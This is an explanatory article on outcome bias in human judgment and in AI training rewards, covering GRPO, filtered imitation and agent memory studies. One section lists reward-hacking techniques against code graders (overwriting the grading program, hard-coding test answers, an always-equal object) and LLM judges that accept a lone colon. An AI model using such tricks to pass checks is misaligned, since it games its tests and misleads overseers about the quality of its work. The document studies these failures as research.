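# Outcome bias in reward signals and whether AI training rewards lucky trajectories

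## What does it mean for a training signal to reward luck?

Outcome bias means rating the same decision, made on the same information, higher when it turns out well. Psychologists know it as a flaw in human judgment, but it also matters in machine learning because many methods for training AI systems reward results, such as an answer that matches the reference, a program that passes its tests, or a won game. These results can come from a good method or from chance, and a reward that depends only on the result is the same in both cases.

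A medical case shows where such a reward goes wrong. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to judge a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The bypass would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Taken at face value, those numbers give him ten more years without surgery and a 92% chance of fifteen with it, or 13.8 on average. Operating is a reasonable choice, and it remains equally reasonable if he dies in surgery, though the students rated it lower when he did. If the operation instead killed 60% of patients, the average would drop to six years, and operating would be a bad decision even for the 40% who were cured.

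| | Patient survives | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Operating at 8% mortality (good decision) | Reward, correctly | No reward, wrongly |
| Operating at 60% mortality (bad decision) | Reward, wrongly | No reward, correctly |

A result-only reward is wrong in two cells of the grid, where a good decision ends in death and where a bad decision ends in a cure. The blog Farnam Street, which lays out the same grid in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Decisions*, describes a bad process with a good outcome as the most dangerous combination, because people who were lucky conclude that they deserved it. For a machine learner the danger is more mechanical, because training makes whatever earned the reward more likely.

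Results are still evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of a bad decision. A program that checks final answers is in roughly the same position, since the answer is its only evidence.

### Trajectories, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, where a system improves through trial and reward, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats one as a policy that takes a problem and the steps written so far and produces the next step. A *trajectory* is everything the model saw, wrote and did in one complete attempt at a task, up to the result. The *return* is a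 trajectory's total reward. In a maths problem with a single reward at the end, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the return is that number.

An *outcome-based reward* depends only on the result, such as whether the final answer matches or the tests pass. *Process-based evaluation* uses a person, model or program to score the steps or decisions themselves. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators mark the first step in each solution that contained a major mistake. Ought, a research organisation that favoured the process approach, illustrates the difference in *The spectrum* (2022) with an AI business adviser. An adviser trained on business returns learns actions that look good in hindsight, while one trained to imitate actions that a well-informed supervisor approves in advance learns actions that look good beforehand.

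A decision or chain of reasoning is *sound* if the available information justifies it, whatever the result. A *lucky success* is a success produced by a method that usually fails.

### Three ways to train on results

*Filtered imitation* samples many trajectories, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to copy them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early version for language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, trains only on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and then repeats the process. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning and describes it as standard for training agents, meaning models that work through a task over many actions. *STaR* explicitly assumes that reasoning which leads to correct answers is better than reasoning which leads to incorrect ones. That is plausible on average,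 but any single trajectory that passes the filter may still contain bad reasoning.

*Policy-gradient methods* change the probabilities of the policy's own actions, raising them after good trajectories and lowering them after bad ones. They do most of the work in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades the result. A common RLVR algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the group's average:

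$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes every word of a successful answer more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that a wrong turn on the way to a right answer gets the same boost as the steps that led there.

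*Return-conditioned learning* trains a model to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. When the user then asks for a high return, the model produces the actions that tended to precede one. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out that this method assumes an action that preceded a good result was a good way to get it.

### Where lucky successes come from

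One source of luck is a *stochastic environment*, where the same action in the same situation can lead to different results, as in surgery. Paster and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which one action always earns a reward, while gambling loses on average but sometimes wins. They name conversation, driving and navigating unfamiliar surroundings as real tasks of this kind. When they wrote, most of the standard benchmarks for learning from recorded trajectories were nearly deterministic, which hid the problem.

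A maths or physics question involves no chance, so the luck comes from the attempt, when a guess or a flawed step happens to produce the right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a clear example. A model looked at two pairs of magnets and chose the correct option, but it reasoned that the first pair attracted, north pole to south, when the picture showed two south poles facing each other. A checker that compares only the chosen option with the correct one would give this response full marks.

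How often luck earns a reward depends heavily on the format of the question. Blind guessing gets a true-or-false question right half the time, a question with four options a quarter of the time, and a question with a six-digit answer almost never. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) splits the probability of reward into a part from correct reasoning and a part from flawed reasoning, which grows when the list of options is short. Luck also depends on the subject. According to *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), the premise behind STaR holds in arithmetic but not in most logic tasks, where bad reasoning often leads to the right answer.

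STaR also makes such accidents easier by giving the model hints. When the model fails a question, STaR shows it the correct answer, asks for reasoning that leads there, and then trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. Because the model already has the answer, it can reach it even if its steps are invalid.

Graders also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in RLVR graders, defines a false positive as a reward for a response that the designer would have wanted to reject. One audit in the survey found a maths checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. In coding tasks, a wrong program can easily pass if there are only a few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises with about three tests each.

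Gupta and Joshi note that whether rewarding a solution with a flawed step is a grading mistake depends on what the reward is for. The checker was right to reward the magnet solution if the designer wanted correct final answers, but the reward was a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

Deliberately exploiting a grader is different from passing it by luck. "Deliberate" here means that the output targets the check instead of the task, whether or not the model is aware of this. Zhang lists the usual forms in code: overwriting the program that does the grading, hard-coding the answers to known tests, or defining an object that counts as equal to anything. Each leaves a visible trick in the code, whereas the wrong programs that pass MBPP's tests look like honest attempts. Exploits are also more reliable than luck. Gupta and Joshi report language-model judges that approve a response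 consisting of a single colon. Because the colon reliably passes such a judge, a policy that produces it often enough for training to reinforce it will produce it more.

So an exploit can begin as an accident, and the literature doesn't always distinguish the two. *ContextRL* calls the magnet answer "reward hacking", the usual name for exploitation. That label doesn't seem to fit well, since the model misread a picture and was rewarded anyway, and nothing in its answer targets the checker.

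### How many successes are lucky?

Suppose that a share $s$ of a policy's attempts at some task are sound. Sound attempts succeed at rate $A$ and unsound ones at rate $B$. Successes then make up $sA + (1-s)B$ of all attempts, and the share of them that are lucky is

$$\text{lucky share} = \frac{(1-s)B}{sA + (1-s)B}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes GRPO using the same three quantities and assumes that $A$ is larger than $B$.

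Suppose $A = 0.9$, $B = 0.1$, and the policy makes 1,000 attempts. If $s = 0.3$, the 300 sound attempts produce 270 successes and the 700 unsound ones produce 70, so 70 of the 340 successes (about 21%) are lucky. On a harder task with $s = 0.05$, the 50 sound attempts produce 45 successes and the 950 unsound ones produce 95, so 95 of the 140 successes (about 68%) are lucky.

The grader is equally good in both cases. Its *discrimination*, the rate at which it rewards sound attempts minus the rate at which it rewards unsound ones, is 0.8 in each. The cases differ only in how rare sound attempts are, just as a decent medical test produces mostly false positives when the disease is rare. With $A$ nine times $B$, lucky successes outnumber sound ones when fewer than one attempt in ten is sound.

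The lucky share is also very sensitive to $B$. Keeping $A$ at 0.9:

| | $B = 0.01$ (answer hard to guess) | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 0.25$ (blind guess among four options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.3$ | 3% | 21% | 39% |
| $s = 0.05$ | 17% | 68% | 84% |

The claim that hard tasks yield the most luck therefore holds when difficulty lowers $s$ without changing the ratio of $B$ to $A$, which is roughly true of multiple-choice questions. A harder open-ended problem may well also be harder to answer correctly by accident, in which case the lucky share rises more slowly or not at all.

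Hard tasks also contribute few successes in total, which limits the damage to a filtered data set. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems. The starting model had solved 34 of these problems at most once in eight tries, and those 34 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers left after filtering. GRPO, however, gives more weight per success to rare successes on hard problems, which are the most likely to be luck. By the formula above, a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each success in a group with six gets about 0.58.

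All these figures describe a single batch of attempts. How the lucky share changes during training depends largely on two further questions.

Repetition can expose luck only if the luck varies from one trial to the next. Baron and Hershey allow that people can properly learn about probabilities from the outcomes of many similar decisions, though not from a single one. If the 60% operation were repeated on a thousand patients, the results would show that it was a bad idea. Repetition doesn't help with a weak test suite because, as Zhang stresses, the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. Guesses fall in between. A policy that picks option B when unsure will be right every time on a question where B is correct, and wrong on most of the others.

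Training algorithms differ in how they use the failures of an unsound method. In the example with $s = 0.05$, unsound attempts succeed 95 times and fail 855 times. Filtered imitation copies the 95 successes and discards the 855 failures. GRPO raises the probability of the 95 and lowers that of the 855. A return-conditioned model may have all 950 in its training data, but as Paster and colleagues point out, conditioning it on a high return restricts it to the trajectories in which the gamble paid off.

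## How strongly do people judge decisions by how they turned out?

Psychologists can isolate outcome bias in people fairly well by describing a decision, giving judges all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and varying only the result. A perfect judge would ignore the result, so any gap between the ratings after good and bad results is bias. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments this way, and the bypass case comes from the first.

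Stating the probabilities also keeps out hindsight bias, a related error that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People who know how something ended overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether a death affects how people judge a decision even when they know the risk was 8%.

### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 20 students were told to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 for a toss-up. The physician's decision to do the bypass averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

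The gap was largest, at about 1.2 points, in the case where a physician had picked one of two equally good diagnostic tests, and it vanished in the case where a physician had ordered a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment.

Every student saw both versions of each case. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understates how much the outcome affects the judgment of someone who sees only one version.

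Part of the effect may arise because physicians may know things a short description leaves out, in which case a death might fairly count against their decision. The gap was indeed smaller when the patient made the decision (0.48 points) than when the physician did (0.80). But this can't explain the third experiment, which replaced medicine with bets on a fair roulette wheel, about which there was nothing further to know. In one case a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Over four such gambles, winning added 9.9 points to the rating.

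Even the result of a gamble the man turned down affected how subjects rated him. When he chose the certain $200, they rated him 15.1 if the wheel would have given him nothing and 9.3 if it would have given him $300.

The fifth experiment compared how subjects judged a bad decision that turned out well and a good one that turned out badly. Subjects imagined another student choosing a deck of cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary and half red, while the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A red first card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck, so switching was wise only if the first card was black. After an unwise switch that led to a second win, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them again and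 one became less willing. After a wise switch that led to a second loss, three became more willing and 12 less. In each case, about half didn't change their minds. All the subjects were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision making.

When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in their first experiment whether results should count, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet each of them had rated decisions higher when they turned out well, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment, subjects predicted the physician's future competence, knowing that someone else performed the operation. Their predictions were 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after good results, even though the analysis left out anyone who thought results were relevant.

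Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. Judging by results is a good rule in ordinary life, and people may apply it where it doesn't work. They also suggest that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, but the evidence for this was mixed. It appeared for physicians' decisions in the second experiment but not for patients' decisions. Finally, some people seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One subject wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

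### Replication and its complications

Twenty students is a small sample for such a well-known effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant saw only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one on the death rate, before rating the decision.

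| Who decided | Patient survived | Patient died | Gap | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Cohen's *d* is the gap divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.10 means that about 78% of the time, a random person who read that the patient survived would rate the physician higher than a random person who read that the patient died. The same two comparisons in 1988 gave 0.53 and 0.21. Aiyer and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, because their participants couldn't repeat an earlier rating and their study used one case instead of fifteen.

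The outcome changed people's ratings a lot, but even after a death the average rating stayed above zero, so people still leaned towards calling the operation correct.

The replication differs from the original on whether people think they should consider the outcome. Asked whether it should count, participants averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people leaned towards no, and their ratings still showed a gap (*d* = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Participants answered the question about outcomes after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. Many people may also mean something different by a good decision. If so, "bias" is the wrong word for their reasoning, but their ratings would be just as poor a guide to whether the decision was sound.

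Neither study asked anyone to rate the decision without knowing the result, so neither shows whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. This matters for a learner because over-crediting lucky successes and over-punishing unlucky failures are different mistakes. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) included a condition with no result. The researchers asked 46 parents to rate other parents' decisions to go against expert advice, on vaccination for example, with a good result, a bad result or none. They expected bad results to affect ratings more, but in some situations good results had the larger effect, and in one high-stakes dilemma ratings with a bad result did not differ significantly from ratings with no result.

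That is a small sample, and experiments on a slightly different question suggest the opposite. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes studies in which people predicted coin flips and then estimated how well they would do on the next ones. Past luck swayed their estimates even though they knew it was luck, and failure lowered expectations more than success raised them. Whether success or failure has the larger effect probably depends on the task.

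In a prominent extension of the effect, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance results influence how ethical people think a decision was, especially when the victim is identifiable. The key preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this. That failure concerns ethical judgments in one study and does not undermine the bypass result.

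People will even credit a decision for a success it didn't cause. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, asked about 400 participants to imagine paying $10 for ten extra tickets in a 100-ticket raffle for a $200 gift card. This is a good purchase because the extra tickets are worth $20 on average. Ticket 50 won in both versions of the scenario. In one, the buyer already held tickets 1 to 60 and would have won without the extra tickets. In the other, the buyer held 1 to 30, bought 31 to 40 and lost. Participants judged the purchase more favorably when the buyer won. GRPO has a similar flaw because it credits every word of a successful answer equally.

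### From ratings to behaviour

Biased ratings do more harm when people act on them, as they did in an experiment by Ratner and Herbst (2005). Students chose between two investments, and most picked the one with the clearly higher expected return. They then saw how it had performed and chose again. Of those who had got a bad result, 23% switched to the investment with the lower expected return, compared with 2% of those who had got a good result. This is about as close as the human experiments come to a training update, because some students changed their policy after a single noisy result.

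Professional sport offers larger samples and higher stakes. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the goal frame, where a few centimetres separate a goal from a miss. In The Conversation, they reported that 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They compared each goal with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in how well the players had performed. The scorers still got much higher match ratings from sports journalists and more playing time in the next match.

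The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, since a goal helps the team however it came about and a match rating may partly reflect that. Playing time is harder to defend because it should depend on how well a player is expected to perform, and the scorers did not go on to play better. According to UTS (2019), the university where Page worked, a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result of the match and when the player was not yet established. A sensible coach does learn more from each performance by a newcomer than by a veteran, but whether a shot off the post goes in or bounces out is almost no evidence of either player's ability.

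Early luck can also compound. Page and Gauriot cite a study of young researchers in the Netherlands, which found that those who narrowly qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed it. In the following years, the winners secured much more funding but did not publish more.

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how coaches in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, changed their teams after wins and losses. In data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that a one-point result carries little information, because teams that win by one and teams that lose by one have almost the same record over the five games before and the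 five games after.

The economists also looked at opponents' free-throw shooting, a source of luck that coaches can hardly influence. Free throws are unopposed shots, and a team takes about 25 per game. Betting markets can't predict which team will shoot them better on a given night. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, a difference of about two and a half points, the coach was half a percentage point more likely to change the starters. The effect is small, but a coach with no outcome bias would show none. *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a Brigham Young University press release, attributes about one extra loss per team each season to the hasty changes.

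In an earlier working paper with the same title, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) found a similar pattern in 5,661 games of American football. Coaches adjusted their attacking strategy after a loss even when the defence was to blame. They also reacted as much to expected results as to surprises, though they should learn nothing from an expected result. *Replication* (2023) confirms the basketball finding and extends it to the top women's league, college basketball and the NFL, but reports that the bias has weakened over time in some cases.

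The evidence from executive pay is harder to interpret. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that oil companies' chief executives gained as much from a rise in company value due to oil prices as from any other rise. In *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, Davis and Hausman (2018) studied 78 American oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016. A 10% rise in oil prices, which the executives don't control, was associated with about 2% more pay. Pay also rose more in good times than it fell in bad ones.

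Company boards may not be making an error of judgment here, however. The effect was stronger where more insiders sat on the board, which suggests that executives have some influence over their own pay. Other economists argue that companies must pay more in a boom to keep their managers, or to get extra effort from them when it is most valuable. Davis and Hausman could not clearly separate these explanations. The football and basketball studies are better evidence of outcome bias, because coaches have a strong incentive to pick the best team.

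### How far should one result move a judgment?

The main objection to this research is that results usually are informative. In an example from Lefgren and colleagues, a home buyer who finds a massive mould problem shortly after the sale may reasonably suspect that the seller knew about it. Baron and Hershey accept this point when the person judging a decision lacks information that the decision-maker had. Someone who has all of that information learns nothing more from the result, which is why the experiments stated the odds.

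In economics, a version of this idea applied to pay is Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, which holds that an employer should reward an imperfect signal of performance to the extent that it indicates performance. Pay should not depend on luck that the employer can observe, such as changes in the oil price, because that makes the manager's income riskier without improving the incentive to work.

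Bayes' rule shows how large the adjustment should be. Suppose a reviewer knows that a physician operated, but not whether the operation carried an 8% risk of death (a good decision) or a 60% risk (a bad one). If the reviewer starts with a probability $p$ that the decision was good, then after the patient survives it becomes

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{0.92\,p}{0.92\,p + 0.40\,(1-p)}$$

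After a death, 0.08 and 0.60 take the place of 0.92 and 0.40.

| Reviewer's belief beforehand that the decision was good | After survival | After death |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 95% | 55% |
| 100% (the reviewer knows the risk was 8%) | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer with no idea about the risk should change their mind a great deal after a death. One who has good reason to trust the physician should become much less sure of the decision but still think it more likely good than bad. One who knows the risk shouldn't change their mind at all. Aiyer's participants knew the risk, provided they believed what they had read, yet their ratings of the physician were still 1.36 points lower after a death.

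In this example, death is stronger evidence about the decision than survival is. Death is 7.5 times as likely after the bad decision as after the good one, whereas survival is only 2.3 times as likely after the good decision as after the bad one. So a stronger reaction to failure isn't always a bias. On a task where most attempts fail whatever the method, success is more informative than failure.

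The coaches' case adds a complication, because they can see the score as well as the result. In the model that Lefgren and colleagues built for their working paper, a coach wonders whether the current game plan is the right one. Leaving aside the chance that the best plan changes between games, a rational coach updates as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{(h-l)(2P-h-l)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

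Here $P$ is the winning margin (negative for a loss), $h$ and $l$ are the average margins under the right and the wrong plan, and $\sigma$ is the random spread from game to game. Suppose a team wins by 3 points on average with the right plan and loses by 3 with the wrong one, and the spread is 12. A coach who starts out 50% sure the plan was right should move to 51% after a one-point win and 49% after a one-point loss. After a 20-point win, the coach should be about 70% sure.

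To add outcome bias, the model multiplies the odds by an extra factor after any win and divides them by it after any loss. With a factor of 1.5, the same one-point win takes the coach to 61% and the same one-point loss to 39%. The difference is now big enough for the coach to change the line-up, although the two performances were practically the same.

Under these assumptions, the right plan wins 60% of its games and the wrong one wins 40%, so someone who learns only that the team won should raise their confidence that the plan was right from 50% to 60%. The coach makes the mistake of reacting in much the same way despite knowing the margin. A program that checks only the final answer is like someone who knows only whether the team won.

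### What reduces the bias

Telling people about outcome bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Baron and Hershey's subjects showed the bias even though they rejected it in principle, and so did the 44 participants in the replication who thought results shouldn't count.

Hiding the result from reviewers prevents outcome bias, because they can't be swayed by something they don't know. But it can also remove evidence they need. In the table above, a reviewer who knows the risk learns nothing useful from hearing whether the patient lived, but for one who doesn't know the risk, the result is the only evidence available. Hiding results therefore suits cases with a full record of what the decision-maker knew.

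Reviewers can compromise by rating the decision before they learn the result. The written rating stays on record, and the result can still prompt them to look for something they missed. The first 1988 experiment supports this indirectly, because many students repeated their earlier rating when they saw the same case again with a different outcome. But this repetition was a side effect of the experiment's design, and some of the first ratings already reflected a result.

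A lighter intervention is to draw attention to the reasons behind a decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which outcome bias shrank when people considered the decision-maker's intentions before giving a rating. In the BYU release, Platt advises looking at how far someone missed a target, as well as whether they missed it, when the margin can be measured.

Organisations can also hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) instead of only for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people judged better when they expected to justify their procedure than when they expected to answer for the result. This was the usual view among psychologists for years. One possible explanation is that pressure over results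 people can't fully control makes them anxious or defensive without showing them how to improve.

A much longer experiment, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite. More than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament were randomly assigned to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. But the process group shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

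There is more reason to judge by outcomes in the tournament than in the bypass case. Forecasters answered many questions, so one lucky guess had little effect on their overall score. They could also depart from the recommended process when they found something better, which is an advantage if the people who wrote the guidelines don't fully know what good forecasting looks like. A hospital that reviews a single operation has far less protection against luck, and it usually has a much better idea of what a sound decision would have been.

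## Do AI judges and AI agents make the same mistake?

Language models now grade other models' work, and some developers use the grades as training rewards. A grader that marked down sound work because of an unlucky outcome would pass this bias on to the model being trained. Agents also evaluate their own work, and after a task an agent may save a lesson to a memory that it reads before later tasks. If the task failed by chance, the lesson may be wrong and can lead to worse decisions later, even without retraining.

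The best evidence is about agents. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often a lesson written after a chance result leads the same model to make a worse choice next time.

### How a chance failure becomes a bad lesson

The study used 256 artificial scenarios, each a routine job such as exporting data or sending invoices. Two tools could do the job at the same cost, and a log showed how often each had succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of those runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a sample scenario, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

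Each scenario came with four scripted accounts of a previous run. In each one, an agent chose either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision), and the run ended in either success or a temporary error. A model read each account and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. ReasoningBank has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones.

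A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It received the log, the previous choice and its result, and one note from memory. The note was sometimes the lesson from the previous run and sometimes an irrelevant fact about the job. Nakayashiki collected 90,084 answers from 11 models, including answers given with several other kinds of note. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

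| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, success | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, chance failure | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, success | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failure | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The second row is the important one. To isolate what the lesson added, Nakayashiki compared how much a failure mattered with each kind of note:

$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

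A failure instead of a success raised the rate of bad choices by 11.5 percentage points with the lesson, but by only 0.3 points with an irrelevant note. The paper reports the difference as an interaction of +0.112, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126.

The lesson had almost no effect without the failure, since models that read the same failure lesson after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. So the harm came from the lesson and the failure together, but the study can't show whether the lesson's advice mattered or whether it just reminded the model of the failure.

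Some of the lessons were sensible advice that the model later misapplied. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool when the first one fails. That is reasonable within a single run, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run and started with a tool that had worked in 196 of 365 runs instead of one that had worked in 309. Grok 4.7 came closer to outcome bias in a lesson that advised against choosing a tool by its long-run average alone and called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break". In one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and that future runs should keep the better tool.

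In half of the scenarios, the log stated that failures were independent one-off events. The interaction was +0.042 in those scenarios and +0.181 in the rest. Without the statement, switching isn't clearly a mistake, because a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so only the +0.042 measures a definite error. The +0.181 still looks suspicious, because models given an irrelevant note had the same reason to suspect a fault and hardly ever switched.

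The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any condition used for the main estimate. Claude Haiku 5.5 (+0.047) and GPT-6 Luna (+0.031) showed small effects. The other six ranged from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only its own lessons, so a model with a large effect may write bad lessons, read them badly, or both.

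### Why did undeserved success do no harm?

In this test, undeserved failure did the harm, while undeserved success of the worse tool had almost no effect. Models that read the lesson from such a success chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of runs, compared with 0.3% for models that read an irrelevant note, and the interaction was +0.002. The largest effect in any single model was +0.031, in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

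Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may be responsible. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. When the worse tool succeeds, the log still shows that the other tool is better. A difference between the scripts could also matter, since the agent gave a reason for its choice only when it chose the better tool.

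The successes also weren't very lucky, because the worse tool worked at least half the time. A tool that fails nine times in ten would be a much better test of whether lucky successes mislead an agent.

For these reasons, the asymmetry probably doesn't carry over to training. A model in this study could check each lesson against hundreds of logged runs, but filtered imitation provides no such log. Filtered imitation also discards failures, so the model never learns a wrong lesson from an unlucky failure, but it still copies lucky successes. Success can mislead even without training. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study by Wei and others on automatically revising the software around an agent, in which a revision could be accepted because of one lucky run.

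### Can better instructions fix it?

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used one instruction for both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, for the six models with clear effects and for all 11 together.

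| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | With the note on sound decisions | Same instruction after both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

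Both interventions helped on average, but neither worked for every model, and both had little effect on Mistral Large 4. The single instruction combines two changes, so its larger benefit could come from treating both results alike or from the explicit option to change nothing.

A more serious concern is that every failure in the study was random. An instruction that stops an agent from overreacting to a random error might also stop it from noticing that a tool has broken, and Nakayashiki didn't test whether it does.

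### From one lesson to a working agent

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The study doesn't estimate how often real agents face a choice like this one, and the models only named a tool without running it. Each model also read only one lesson, once. A working agent may accumulate hundreds of lessons and retrieve a few at a time, so bad lessons could reinforce each other or good ones could outweigh them. Many agents also lack a reliable log, which could make them depend more on their lessons but would also make a single failure more informative.

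Stored records can influence a model's decisions even if nobody writes a lesson from them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, showed models three similar past cases and had them decide refund and insurance requests. In one example, a customer wanted a refund because an update had removed a game's online mode. The customer had played the game for too long to be guaranteed a refund, but the company could still choose to grant one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". Across 65 borderline requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points.

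Those decisions were not chance outcomes, and past approvals are reasonable evidence of how a company uses its discretion. The effect was also much smaller, at 9 points, when the past cases resembled a different request. Still, the experiment shows how a few wrong entries in an agent's records could lead it to repeat the error on similar cases.

### Do AI judges hold bad results against a decision?

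A researcher could test a model for outcome bias directly by giving it the bypass case with the risk stated, varying only whether the patient lives, and asking it to rate the decision. A limited search found no published experiment that does this with current models as graders.

Human ratings for such a comparison already exist. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which collected answers from more than 2,000 people for building AI simulations of them, includes a version of the bypass case. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. The stated risk of death was 8% in the version where he lived and 2% in the version where he died, so people gave the better decision the lower rating.

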